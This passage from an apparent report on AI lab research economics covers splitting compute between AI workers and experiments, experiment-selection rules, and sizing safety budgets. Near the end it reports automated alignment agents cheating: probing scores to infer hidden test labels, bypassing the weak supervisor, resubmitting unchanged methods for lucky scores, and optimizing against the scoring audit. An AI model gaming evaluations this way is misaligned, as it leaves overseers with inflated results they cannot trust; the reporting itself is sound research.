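At that rate, the fourfold rise in A used above requires a gain of 5 to 9 points. A model that uses five times as much compute per worker needs to score about 5 to 11 points higher to be worth using. The estimates behind these numbers go back to 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that they combine two studies with different tasks and generations of models. A lab would get a better estimate by running both models on a sample of its own tasks.

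An average exchange rate also doesn't show which tasks weak workers can't do at all. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. So far, according to the paper, such agents have found the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. Once the robots have picked everything within reach, more robots of the same height don't help. A lab whose workers have stopped finding improvements to a training script should therefore try a better model on it before running more copies of the current one.

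### Limits on parallel work

The CES formula has no limit on how many workers a lab can use at once. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements one after another. Trammell proposes that effective research input is the smaller of the raw input and the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together.

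Such limits apply to both experiments and AI workers. Many experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a lab run more experiments at once but don't make any single one finish sooner. Workers have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine their code. Copies of one model can do this more easily in some ways, because they can start with the same context and read the same logs, and new copies don't need months of training. But they also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

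Forecasters allow for this by giving extra parallel labor less weight. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), coding labor enters to the power of about 0.5, so four times as many workers count as twice as much labor. With σ = 1 and labor entering to the power λ, the workers' best share becomes

a = αλ/(αλ + 1 − α)

For α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the AI workers' share of compute is 33 percent instead of 50. The same forecasters also assume diminishing returns to experiment compute, with an exponent of 0.65, which raises the share to 43 percent. Diminishing returns to the number of workers also favor models that use more compute per copy. Running a fifth as many copies now reduces labor by a factor of about 2.2 instead of 5, so the larger model needs a smaller advantage to be worth using.

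Nobody knows the value of λ for AI workers, and better tools for coordinating agents would raise it. Trammell suggests having larger and larger groups of agents work for a fixed period on a well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. This would show when additional agents start repeating each other's work. A lab could run this test on its own agents.

### The attempt to measure σ

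*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) contains the only direct estimate of σ for AI labs. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that labs should use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, and that the size of this increase shows how easily one can replace the other.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the dates they list add up to 25. Headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. The price of compute is the rental price per unit of arithmetic for the chips each lab was probably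 using. No figures for research compute existed, so they assumed that every lab spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year, which is the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

They fitted two equations. The simpler one treats compute as compute:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ·ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for doubts about the data. A value that high would make labor and compute strong substitutes.

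The other equation assumes that what matters is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best models. Each of these experiments needs more compute as models get bigger, so Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the right-hand side, with a coefficient that should equal 1−σ. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in this theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labor and experiments perfect complements.

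The answers differ because arithmetic got much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Labs meanwhile spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If compute is measured in arithmetic, labs bought so much more of it as the price fell that they must have been substituting it for people. But if it is measured in near-frontier experiments, labs kept paying for them as the price rose, which suggests that people can't do the research without them.

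The assumed ratio of research compute to training compute makes the second estimate much less reliable. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every lab could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, and Whitfill and Wu concede that this could make the result badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, where it cancels. The estimate of σ then depends only on how headcount changed with relative prices at a given level of training compute, which is weak evidence about experiments.

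The first estimate is less certain than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when only data from 2020 onward are used, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their robustness checks qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes.

In the earlier example, where A rises from 1 to 4, workers would get 90 percent of the compute if σ were 2.58, 46 percent if it were 0.89, and 20 percent if it were zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. The data also come from before AI workers mattered, so they show how labs traded off people against chips. AI workers may differ from people in speed and ability as well as in number.

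The frontier version of the equation seems to better describe ideas that a lab can trust only after a large run, while the simpler version seems to fit ideas that need only a small test. A lab works on both kinds, so its teams may have different elasticities and need different splits of compute.

### What a lab could measure for itself

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. This is expensive, though using AI workers as the labor would make it cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

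Under the CES formula, researchers and compute are complements if the product of the first two answers is smaller than the third, and substitutes if it is larger. If managers say 1.3 for researchers, 1.4 for compute and 2 for both, the product is 1.82 and σ is about 0.55. If they say 1.35 and 1.45 instead, σ is about 0.85. Few managers could tell 1.3 from 1.35, so the survey might show whether a lab's σ is above or below 1 but would give only a rough value for it.

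### Greenblatt's exponents

Ryan Greenblatt skips the estimation of σ. In an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), he proposes

speed of AI R&D = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here means how many times faster everyone at the company works, and compute means experiment compute. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt reasons that if people worked X times faster and had X times the experiment compute, research would go X times faster. He chose 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute by his own judgment, and he also finds 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.3 and 0.7, somewhat plausible. He offers the formula only for changes of less than about 30 times. If people work four times faster with the same experiment compute, research speeds up by a factor of 2.1 with his central exponents, 2.6 with a labor exponent of 0.7, and 1.5 with a labor exponent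 of 0.3.

This is the Cobb-Douglas case, so σ is 1 and the best split doesn't change as workers improve. If AI workers supplied all the labor, they would get 55 percent of the compute, or between 30 and 70 percent with the alternative exponents. But Redwood Research stresses that making everyone X times faster helps much more than hiring X times as many people, and a lab that adds AI workers is mostly increasing their number, not their speed. If labor grows only with the square root of the number of workers, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the AI workers' share falls from 55 percent to 38 percent, and the range becomes 18 to 54 percent.

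Spending offers a partial check on the exponents. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a lab minimizes its costs, each input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by 1 percent, which in the Cobb-Douglas case is the input's exponent. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at about $9.7 billion. Subtracting $4.1 billion of R&D compute and $2.7 billion of inference leaves $2.9 billion for everything else, including all staff. Even if all of that had paid for researchers, labor would have been only 41 percent of research spending, or slightly more after removing final training runs from the compute bill. This suggests a labor exponent below 0.55, though within Greenblatt's range. It is weak evidence, because a lab can't hire a thousand more excellent researchers at the going wage and may spend less on labor than it would like.

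### A model with constant compute

The CES formula describes a single moment, but ideas accumulate, and later work builds on them. Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues take as their starting point, describes that process. A version for a lab whose stock of chips has stopped growing looks like this, with I for the stock of ideas found so far:

new ideas per month = k · (I^u · worker compute)^λ · (I^v · experiment compute)^κ · I^(−δ)

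With the number of chips fixed, new ideas arrive at a rate proportional to I^(λu + κv − δ), where I is the stock of ideas. Here u is how strongly better ideas raise the research labor each chip yields, v is how strongly they reduce the compute each experiment needs, and δ is how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. The parameters λ and κ allow for diminishing returns to labor and experiments. If λu + κv − δ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without new hardware, and the debate about a software intelligence explosion is over whether this could happen.

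In this model, the best share of compute for the AI workers is λ/(λ+κ), however good the workers become. The lab also doesn't have to trade later progress for present progress, because the split that produces the most ideas this month also leaves the largest stock of ideas to build on next month.

With a CES function inside the model, σ matters again. The ratio of worker compute to experiment compute changes with I^((u−v)(σ−1)), so u and v affect it only through the gap between them. If a new training method halves the compute needed for every experiment while a better model doubles the labor from each chip, the best split stays the same for any σ. The two rates could easily differ, since experiments consist largely of training and workers run on inference. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, v is zero because a lab that finds a more efficient method uses it to build a more capable model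 at full size, and a full-size experiment takes as many chips as before.

AI workers can also make experiments more valuable by getting better at predicting a large model's behavior from tests on a small one. The derivation of the best split treats every improvement in workers as extra labor, so it overstates how far the split should move when part of the improvement makes experiments more valuable.

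### Comparison with the reported split

These formulas put the workers' share anywhere from about 20 to 90 percent. Published figures are much lower. The closest to a reported share is Anthropic's 12 percent in July 2026, assuming EconoTimes interpreted it correctly. OpenAI has published the 100-fold growth but not the level it reached, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what fraction of R&D spending goes to running AI workers. Still, the direction of change is consistent with AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which in 2025 expected leading labs to move compute away from pretraining and outside customers and toward uses such as automating research.

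Anthropic's figure is a share of all R&D compute, including final training runs, which the formulas leave out. If those runs take 10 to 20 percent of R&D compute, Anthropic's 12 percent becomes 13 to 15 percent of the remainder, which is too small a change to close the gap.

Human labor could close the gap completely. With Greenblatt's central exponents, 12 percent is the best share if replacing the human researchers with AI workers would take about as much compute as the lab's whole R&D stock. With an exponent of 0.3 on labor, replacing them would have to take a quarter of the stock, and with 0.7, nearly twice the stock. All three amounts are plausible while AI workers still can't do much of what the best researchers do, so the reported share is not evidence that Anthropic runs too few or too many AI workers.

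## Choosing which experiments to fund and when to stop them

However a lab splits its research compute, its people and AI workers will propose more experiments than its chips can run. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026) recounts a conversation in which Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, described how the team chooses among them. It weighs an experiment's cost against its benefit and asks whether the answer would be useful "to making Claude smarter," so an interesting question is not enough. The experiments that pass help the people who decide on the big training runs reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute.

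Testing an idea for the first time often takes little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two openly released models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the original papers. About half would have needed no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and about half could have been developed on eight H100s. The estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed the innovations at scale, which can take far more compute.

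Economists and statisticians have solved several simplified versions of the problem of dividing money among uncertain projects, but each version depends on at least one assumption that doesn't hold for an AI lab.

### Which idea to test first

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the case in which a firm can look into several alternatives but will use only the best one. The firm knows the cost of each test and the odds of each payoff, and a test reveals the payoff exactly. Each project has an index z, which solves

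cost = E[max(payoff − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the payoff exceeds z, counting shortfalls as zero. If the firm already had a result worth z, the test would be just worth its cost. The firm tests projects from highest z to lowest and stops once its best result exceeds the z of every untested project.

Suppose two projects each cost 1 to test. One pays 5 with 80 percent probability, the other pays 30 with 10 percent probability, and both otherwise pay nothing. For such projects, z is the payoff from success minus cost ÷ probability, which gives 3.75 for the safer project and 20 for the long shot. The firm should test the long shot first, even though its expected net payoff is 2, compared with 3 for the safer project.

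Starting with the long shot is better because, if it succeeds, the firm can stop without paying for the other test. If the firm starts with the safe project, it always pays for both tests, because even a success yields only 5 and the firm will still want to try for 30. Starting with the long shot is worth 4.7 on average, and starting with the safe project is worth 4.6. The difference comes from the 10 percent chance of saving the one unit that the second test costs.

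If the lab has chips for only one of the two tests, it should test the safe project. Weitzman acknowledges that the rule can give the wrong order when the searcher can test only some of the projects, which is normal for a lab that always has more projects waiting.

The assumption that only the best result counts also fits some choices better than others. It fits a choice between two new optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's weights), because a training run uses only one, but a run can use both a better optimizer and a better data filter. If the gains add up, the two projects in the example are worth 5 together whichever runs first, and a lab short of chips should rank projects by expected payoff per chip-hour.

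Later work relaxed some of the other assumptions. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that an index rule remains optimal in many cases where the searcher learns about the odds while searching. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, let the searcher adopt an option without testing it, as a lab does when it adds an untested, low-risk change to its next big run. This can change both the best order for testing options and the best time to stop.

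### Returning to a line of work

A lab funds some work on an idea such as data filtering, looks at the results, and decides whether to fund more. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payoffs. On each play, the gambler either explores a machine they know little about or exploits the one that has paid best so far.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a simple rule called UCB1. After n plays in total, the gambler gives each machine a score and plays the one with the highest:

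score = average payoff + √(2 ln n ÷ number of times played)

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that after 100 trials, a lab has funded one line of research 90 times with an average payoff of 0.6 and another 10 times with an average of 0.5. The scores are 0.92 and 1.46, so the lab funds the less-tested line next.

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's loss from playing inferior machines grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, but this guarantee is of little use to a lab. If two lines of research differ by 0.1 in average payoff, the proof limits trials of the worse one to about 800 × ln n, where n is the total number of trials. That limit is higher than n itself until the lab has run about 7,000 trials. UCB1 may still do well before then, but it also assumes that each machine's average payoff stays constant, while researchers usually find the easiest improvements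 in a line of research first. It is also designed to maximize total payoff, while a lab may care mostly about finding one large improvement.

A lab can solve this problem exactly if it can assign probabilities to what each line of research will produce and discounts later payoffs at a constant rate. It calculates a Gittins index for each line and always works on the line with the highest index. The index is roughly the guaranteed payoff that would be as attractive as being free to continue the line for as long as it looks good. *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market* (2021) credits the proof to John Gittins and a co-author in 1974 and to Gittins in 1979.

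Weitzman's z applies the same idea to one-time tests. Scully and Terenin (2025) use it in *The Gittins Index* to show why looking only one test ahead is not enough. In their example, a searcher has a result worth 10 and can pay 1 to test either of two projects. The first yields 14 half the time, and the second yields 18 a fifth of the time. After the cost of testing, the first test adds 1 on average and the second adds 0.6. Starting with the second is still better because its index is 13, while the first's is 12. The searcher ends up with an average of 11.4 after testing costs, compared with 11.3 when starting with the first.

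The Gittins solution requires that a line of work not change while nobody works on it. Research ideas can change in that time, since a new base model or a rival's paper can make a shelved idea much more or less promising. Scully and Terenin concede that few problems meet the conditions exactly, but find that the Gittins index often works well as an approximation.

### Halving the field

Successive halving began as a method for a general kind of bandit problem. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to a problem much closer to a lab's: sharing compute among training runs with different settings. The lab gives every candidate a little compute, drops the worse half, and repeats with more compute for each survivor. With 8 ideas and 4 rounds of 8 units each, it looks like this:

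| Round | Ideas still running | New units for each | Total received by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 15 |

An even split of the 32 units would give each idea 4, but here the four worst ideas get 1 each and the winner gets 15, provided its training can resume where the previous round stopped. The last round eliminates nothing, but it gives the lab a longer run of the winner.

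The lab drops ideas that start slowly and does not return to them. The invented idea from the first section was to show a model its hardest texts last. Until it reaches those texts, the model trains only on easier ones, so the run's ranking after one unit may have nothing to do with the idea's merit. If four other ideas look better at that point, the lab stops the run and never learns whether the idea works.

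*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) shows when early results are enough to choose between two training runs. A lab can reliably tell which run will finish with the lower error once each run's current error differs from its final error by less than half the gap between the two final errors. Labs therefore need a few long runs when training is slow or the final results are close, but can use many short runs when differences appear early.

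A lab often doesn't know which situation it is in, so Hyperband tries several versions of successive halving. With a maximum of 8 units per run, it would start 8 ideas at 1 unit, 6 at 2 units, 4 at 4 units and 4 at the full 8 units. Each version uses 32 units, or 128 in all. Although this is four times the compute of a single version, Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular methods that use past results to choose the next settings.

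Basic Hyperband picks settings at random. *DEHB* (2021) identifies this as a weakness in longer searches, because the method doesn't use the results of earlier trials to choose new settings. A lab's researchers learn from earlier results, so Hyperband's halving schedule is more useful to them than its random choice of settings.

### How well small tests predict large runs

Choosing training data is the best-studied case. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (weights). Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models correctly identified which of two would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80 percent of the time. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same compute. Partly trained models predicted as well as fully trained ones that had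 used equal compute, which is encouraging for successive halving. But results on some benchmarks were hard to predict at every size, and a frontier lab has to extrapolate to models with far more than 1 billion parameters.

A slight change in training settings can reverse the result of a small test. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model on two versions of a dataset, one with duplicates removed more strictly. A slightly higher learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights, changed which version looked better. Comparing datasets at the same settings can mislead because a lab will later tune the settings to the dataset it chooses. Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the correlation between the small models'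 ranking of the datasets and the ranking from tuned models of 1 billion parameters to above 0.95.

Model size alone can also reverse a ranking. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating a Wikipedia-based dataset 36 times worked better than 24 times at 35 million parameters, but worse at 80 million, only a little more than twice the size. Small runs alone can't show whether their results hold at larger scales, as *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out, so a lab has to use some of its large runs to check. Those runs should include a few ideas that failed the small test, because retesting only the ideas that passed wouldn't show how many good ones the lab had rejected.

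An imperfect test can still be worth running. In an invented example, a large run costs 20 units and tries an idea that has a 10 percent chance of working and would be worth 100 units if it worked. Running it straight away loses 10 units on average. A small test costs 1 unit and passes 80 percent of good ideas and 20 percent of bad ones. If the lab does the large run only after a pass, it gains 1.8 units on average. If the test instead passes 30 percent of bad ideas, the average gain falls to zero. Whether the idea is worth pursuing therefore depends on how misleading the lab's small tests are, which few labs can know without checking.

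### When to stop

The small test in this example makes a losing project worth starting because the lab can back out. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, extended the reasoning to projects with many stages and a go or no-go decision at each one. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the current estimate of the benefit, and σ the standard deviation of that estimate. The project should continue if

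C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose finishing costs 10. If σ is 5, the lab should continue as long as it expects a benefit above about 7.9. If σ is 12.5, it should continue as long as it expects any benefit at all, although seeing the project through regardless would lose money on average. More uncertainty is a reason to keep going, because the lab can collect the good surprises and walk away from the bad ones.

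The formula doesn't include compute already spent. A run that has used 90 percent of its budget should get the remaining 10 percent only if that compute would be more useful there than in the next experiment in the queue.

Roberts and Weitzman assume that benefits come only after the last stage and that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. A cheap early test that settles most of the question breaks the second assumption and makes starting even more attractive. An expensive confirming run that settles everything at the end makes starting less attractive, because the lab spends nearly the whole budget before it learns whether it should have stopped.

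### Ideas that fail together

These rules are all harder to use when projects share a weakness. Ten independent ideas with a 10 percent chance each give a lab a 65 percent chance of at least one success. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance may be barely above 10 percent. Returns within a line of work also diminish, so the eleventh variant of a good idea may be worth less than the first test of a mediocre idea from another line.

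AI workers seem prone to this kind of crowding. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming task. The runs got stuck at scores between 68 and 100, and more compute did little to close the gaps. Most runs kept refining solutions similar to their early ones, which Cai and colleagues call staying in an "idea basin."

Their remedy is to split the agent into four copies at the start, and again when a third and two-thirds of the budget has been used. The later copies keep the files but start with an empty conversation. Each copy gets about 6 percent of the budget, and only the best of each four continues, so these parallel trials use about 72 percent in total. Across 13 tasks, the method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs with the same total budget. On an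 11-task subset, splitting alone scored 0.57, clearing the conversation alone scored 0.55, and doing both scored 0.71. The single long run still did better on one task, which involved breaking a cipher.

The budget here covers only the text the agent reads and writes, at about $60 to $1,000 per run. The tasks also return a score quickly and without error. A lab whose experiments occupy thousands of chips for days couldn't discard three out of four branches as readily.

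### Research agents that manage a budget

*PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes a research agent explore less as its budget runs down. The system keeps a tree of research plans and picks the next branch with a probability proportional to its average score raised to the power α, where α is 1 divided by the fraction of the budget that remains, up to a maximum of 10. If two branches average 0.6 and 0.5, the better one gets 55 percent of the picks at the start and 86 percent when a tenth of the budget is left. This makes sense because little budget would remain to build on a late discovery.

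The system scored 0.774 on 12 tasks in which an agent must rediscover known findings about AI. AutoResearch, a simpler loop that keeps modifying its current best attempt, scored 0.702. The system made an average of 13 attempts per task, compared with 27 for AutoResearch. More than half of the gain comes from one task. Without that task, the scores are 0.753 and 0.727.

Yu and colleagues also compared selection rules on eight tasks, keeping the rest of the system the same. Their own rule averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always picking the best branch, 0.551 for a relative of the upper-confidence rule, and 0.546 for picking at random. But in their other results, AutoResearch, which has no tree, scored 0.584 on the same eight tasks. With one search per task and method, the differences are too small to show that their rule chooses better research. The saving in attempts is more convincing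 because it appeared on 23 of 24 tasks, and it matters to a lab because every attempt uses experiment compute. However, Yu and colleagues counted only tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and did not match chip-hours across methods.

In both systems, a fixed schedule or formula allocates resources. *RSIGym* (2026) leaves more of the decision to the agent, which can see its balance at any time and chooses how much to spend on generating data, training models and evaluating them. When the money runs out, the environment stops any training run in progress. *AIM* (2026) treats choosing ideas as a search under a limit on experiments or running time, which is closer than a token limit to what a lab has to ration.

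### Why safety projects lose

All of these rules need a payoff to measure, but the payoff from safety research often comes late or is an accident that doesn't happen. A halving contest eliminates a project in the first round if it shows nothing after its first unit of compute. A bandit rule that records a zero for every month without a result soon moves compute to other projects.

Suppose a new monitoring method cuts the chance of a serious incident from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, and an incident would cost 1,000 units. The method is then worth 10 units a year. But most years would pass without an incident whether or not the lab used the method, and the lab would need more than 2,000 years of data with it and as many without it to detect the difference reliably. The same problem applies to any method that prevents rare events.

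Weitzman's rule, which favors long shots with large payoffs, fails for safety research because it assumes that a test reveals what a project is worth, and a safety test often can't do that.

Choosing a single winner is also a poor way to pick safeguards. Suppose a lab has three detectors for dangerous behavior. The first misses 10 percent of cases. The second misses 12 percent, including everything the first misses. The third misses 30 percent, but independently of the first. Halving eliminates the third because it misses the most, but using it with the first would reduce misses to 3 percent. Using the second with the first would leave them at 10 percent.

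Economists call a version of this the multitask problem. When an employer rewards the part of a job that is easy to measure, people neglect the rest. Moskovitz's criterion, whether an experiment helps make Claude smarter, would have the same effect if a lab applied it to all its research, though he was describing only his own team's work. Safety experiments would then pass mainly when they also improved capabilities. Moskovitz gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a safety project and made chatbots much more useful. A better way to detect deception might fail the criterion because it brings no such benefit.

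Labs can partly fix this by measuring safety work better. A lab can plant known misbehavior in its logs and count how much each monitor catches, which gives a score within days. Successive halving is then a reasonable way to choose among monitors, as long as the planted cases resemble the failures the lab fears. Slow projects, whether in safety or capabilities, need a guaranteed minimum of compute before anyone compares them with others.

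A reserved safety budget goes further by removing the comparison with capability research. The drawback is that it can hold compute that would be more valuable in capability research. Suppose the last unit of compute in capability research is worth 1, and the last unit in the safety reserve is worth 0.4 by the lab's metrics. Reserving that last unit is justified only if the metrics leave out at least 60 percent of the safety work's true value. That is quite plausible for work on rare disasters but much less so for work whose results customers notice within weeks.

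A reserve also gives teams a reason to relabel capability work as safety research, and it can leave chips idle when safety researchers have no experiment ready. The lab can avoid most of this idle time by lending the chips to jobs that can stop at short notice. The chips remain reserved only if safety researchers can get them back without arguing for them at a daily allocation meeting.

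## Deciding how much compute safety research should get

With a reserve, safety research doesn't have to compete with capability research for every allocation of compute, but somebody still has to decide how large the reserve should be. That depends on how much an additional chip-hour would help, which varies greatly from one kind of safety research to another.

### What more compute buys, by kind of work

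Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model while it computes. One of their more expensive tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to sort a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts. As a rough rule, running a network takes two operations per weight for each token, and training it takes six. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights processes a billion tokens on chips with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, at 30 percent utilization. This takes about 185 chip-hours, or $370 at $2 an hour. Training an autoencoder on those tokens to sort 10,000 internal values into 16 million concepts takes another 1,800 chip-hours. Training one for each of the model's 100 layers takes about 178,000 chip-hours and costs about $356,000. These inputs are invented, but they show how quickly the cost grows when researchers cover a whole model.

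Tools that need less compute may work nearly as well. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a model's existing neurons, which need no extra training. In openly released models, these neurons steered behavior about as well as trained tools did. Classifiers trained on labeled examples were usually better at detecting harmful text, so the extra compute helped more with detection than with steering.

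The aims of interpretability research have changed too. According to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team spent 2025 moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of models toward problems it could help solve directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favors work likely to matter within 6 to 18 months. That team looks for misbehavior that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and investigates the causes of incidents. Investigating an incident is probably limited more by experts' time than by computing power.

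Training experiments on alignment methods can take very little compute when the models are small. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each method got about half an hour of training on a single H200 chip. If all 1,601 methods used the full half hour, training took about 800 chip-hours, less than half a percent of the confirming run in the first section's invented example. But most of the models had only 2 to 7 billion weights. For a model 500 times larger, the same amount of training text would take about 250 chip-hours per method and 400,000 in all. More compute therefore lets researchers experiment on models that resemble the ones people are worried about.

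Testing for dangerous or deceptive behavior takes a lot of compute when the behavior is rare. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure at least once, a lab needs about 3 ÷ p runs, where p is the chance of failure in each run. If a run occupies one chip for 20 minutes, looking for a one-in-a-thousand failure takes 1,000 chip-hours, and a one-in-100,000 failure takes 100,000. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only in agentic work lasting days, which would also make each run take far more compute.

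### Whether safety research is short of people or chips

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment research. They report having "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them." If they are right, most extra chips would sit idle until someone was available to use them.

Anthropic's spending supports this view. The company spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July through September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If about 4 percent of that went to safety research, as the figures for July suggest, the quarter's safety budget was about $400 million. That could pay for about 22,000 experiments like the main one by Wen and colleagues, which cost $18,000, but no lab has that many well-posed safety problems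 ready to study.

OpenAI reportedly refused some requests for compute from members of its main long-term safety team in 2024. A lab can easily be short of both people for its small projects and chips for its large ones. Researchers also request less compute than they need, because those who expect a refusal stop proposing large runs.

AI workers weaken the argument about people because labs can use compute to get more research labor. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for the inference behind each AI researcher, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers in their study. At those rates, one hour of a person's time costs the same as about 37 hours of an AI worker's. Whether that trade is good depends on how valuable the AI workers' research is.

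### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Wen and colleagues gave AI workers a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. If models become smarter than people, people will have to train them using judgments that are sometimes wrong. To imitate this, a small model labels the training data for a larger one. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (method's result − weak teacher's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − weak teacher's result)

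A score of 0 means the larger model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would have if all the labels had been correct.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five days, each in its own sandbox, and shared findings and code through a forum. They scored 0.97 and cost about $22 per agent-hour, including the experiments.

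The result held up less well elsewhere. When the researchers applied two of the agents' ideas to mathematics and coding, one worked on both and the other failed on coding. They also tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the score improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was how they drew out the model's preferences, but the method has not yet been shown to work in production training, the test that matters most to a lab.

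The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which were correct, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Some worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, and limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

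Chen and colleagues built a stricter test. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method had to improve results on every benchmark for that failure to score well. One more benchmark was withheld until the end. The leading method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures, and the selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

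Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On the seven failures that people worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because each of the agents' winning scores was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck.

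Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported as winners came from cheating. The true rate may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8, which also ran the agents, judged which suspected cases were cheating.

In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. If the improvement held up, it would have taken remarkably few resources. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same automated audit that produced the score, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement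 learning on other tasks.

The two experiments had conflicting results on how much human direction the agents need. Wen and colleagues got faster progress by assigning each agent a different line of research. Without these assignments, the agents crowded into a few popular approaches. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting agents on human ideas, but they used a newer model and gave all their agents a survey of the literature. Either of these could explain the difference.

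### Why safety results are harder to check

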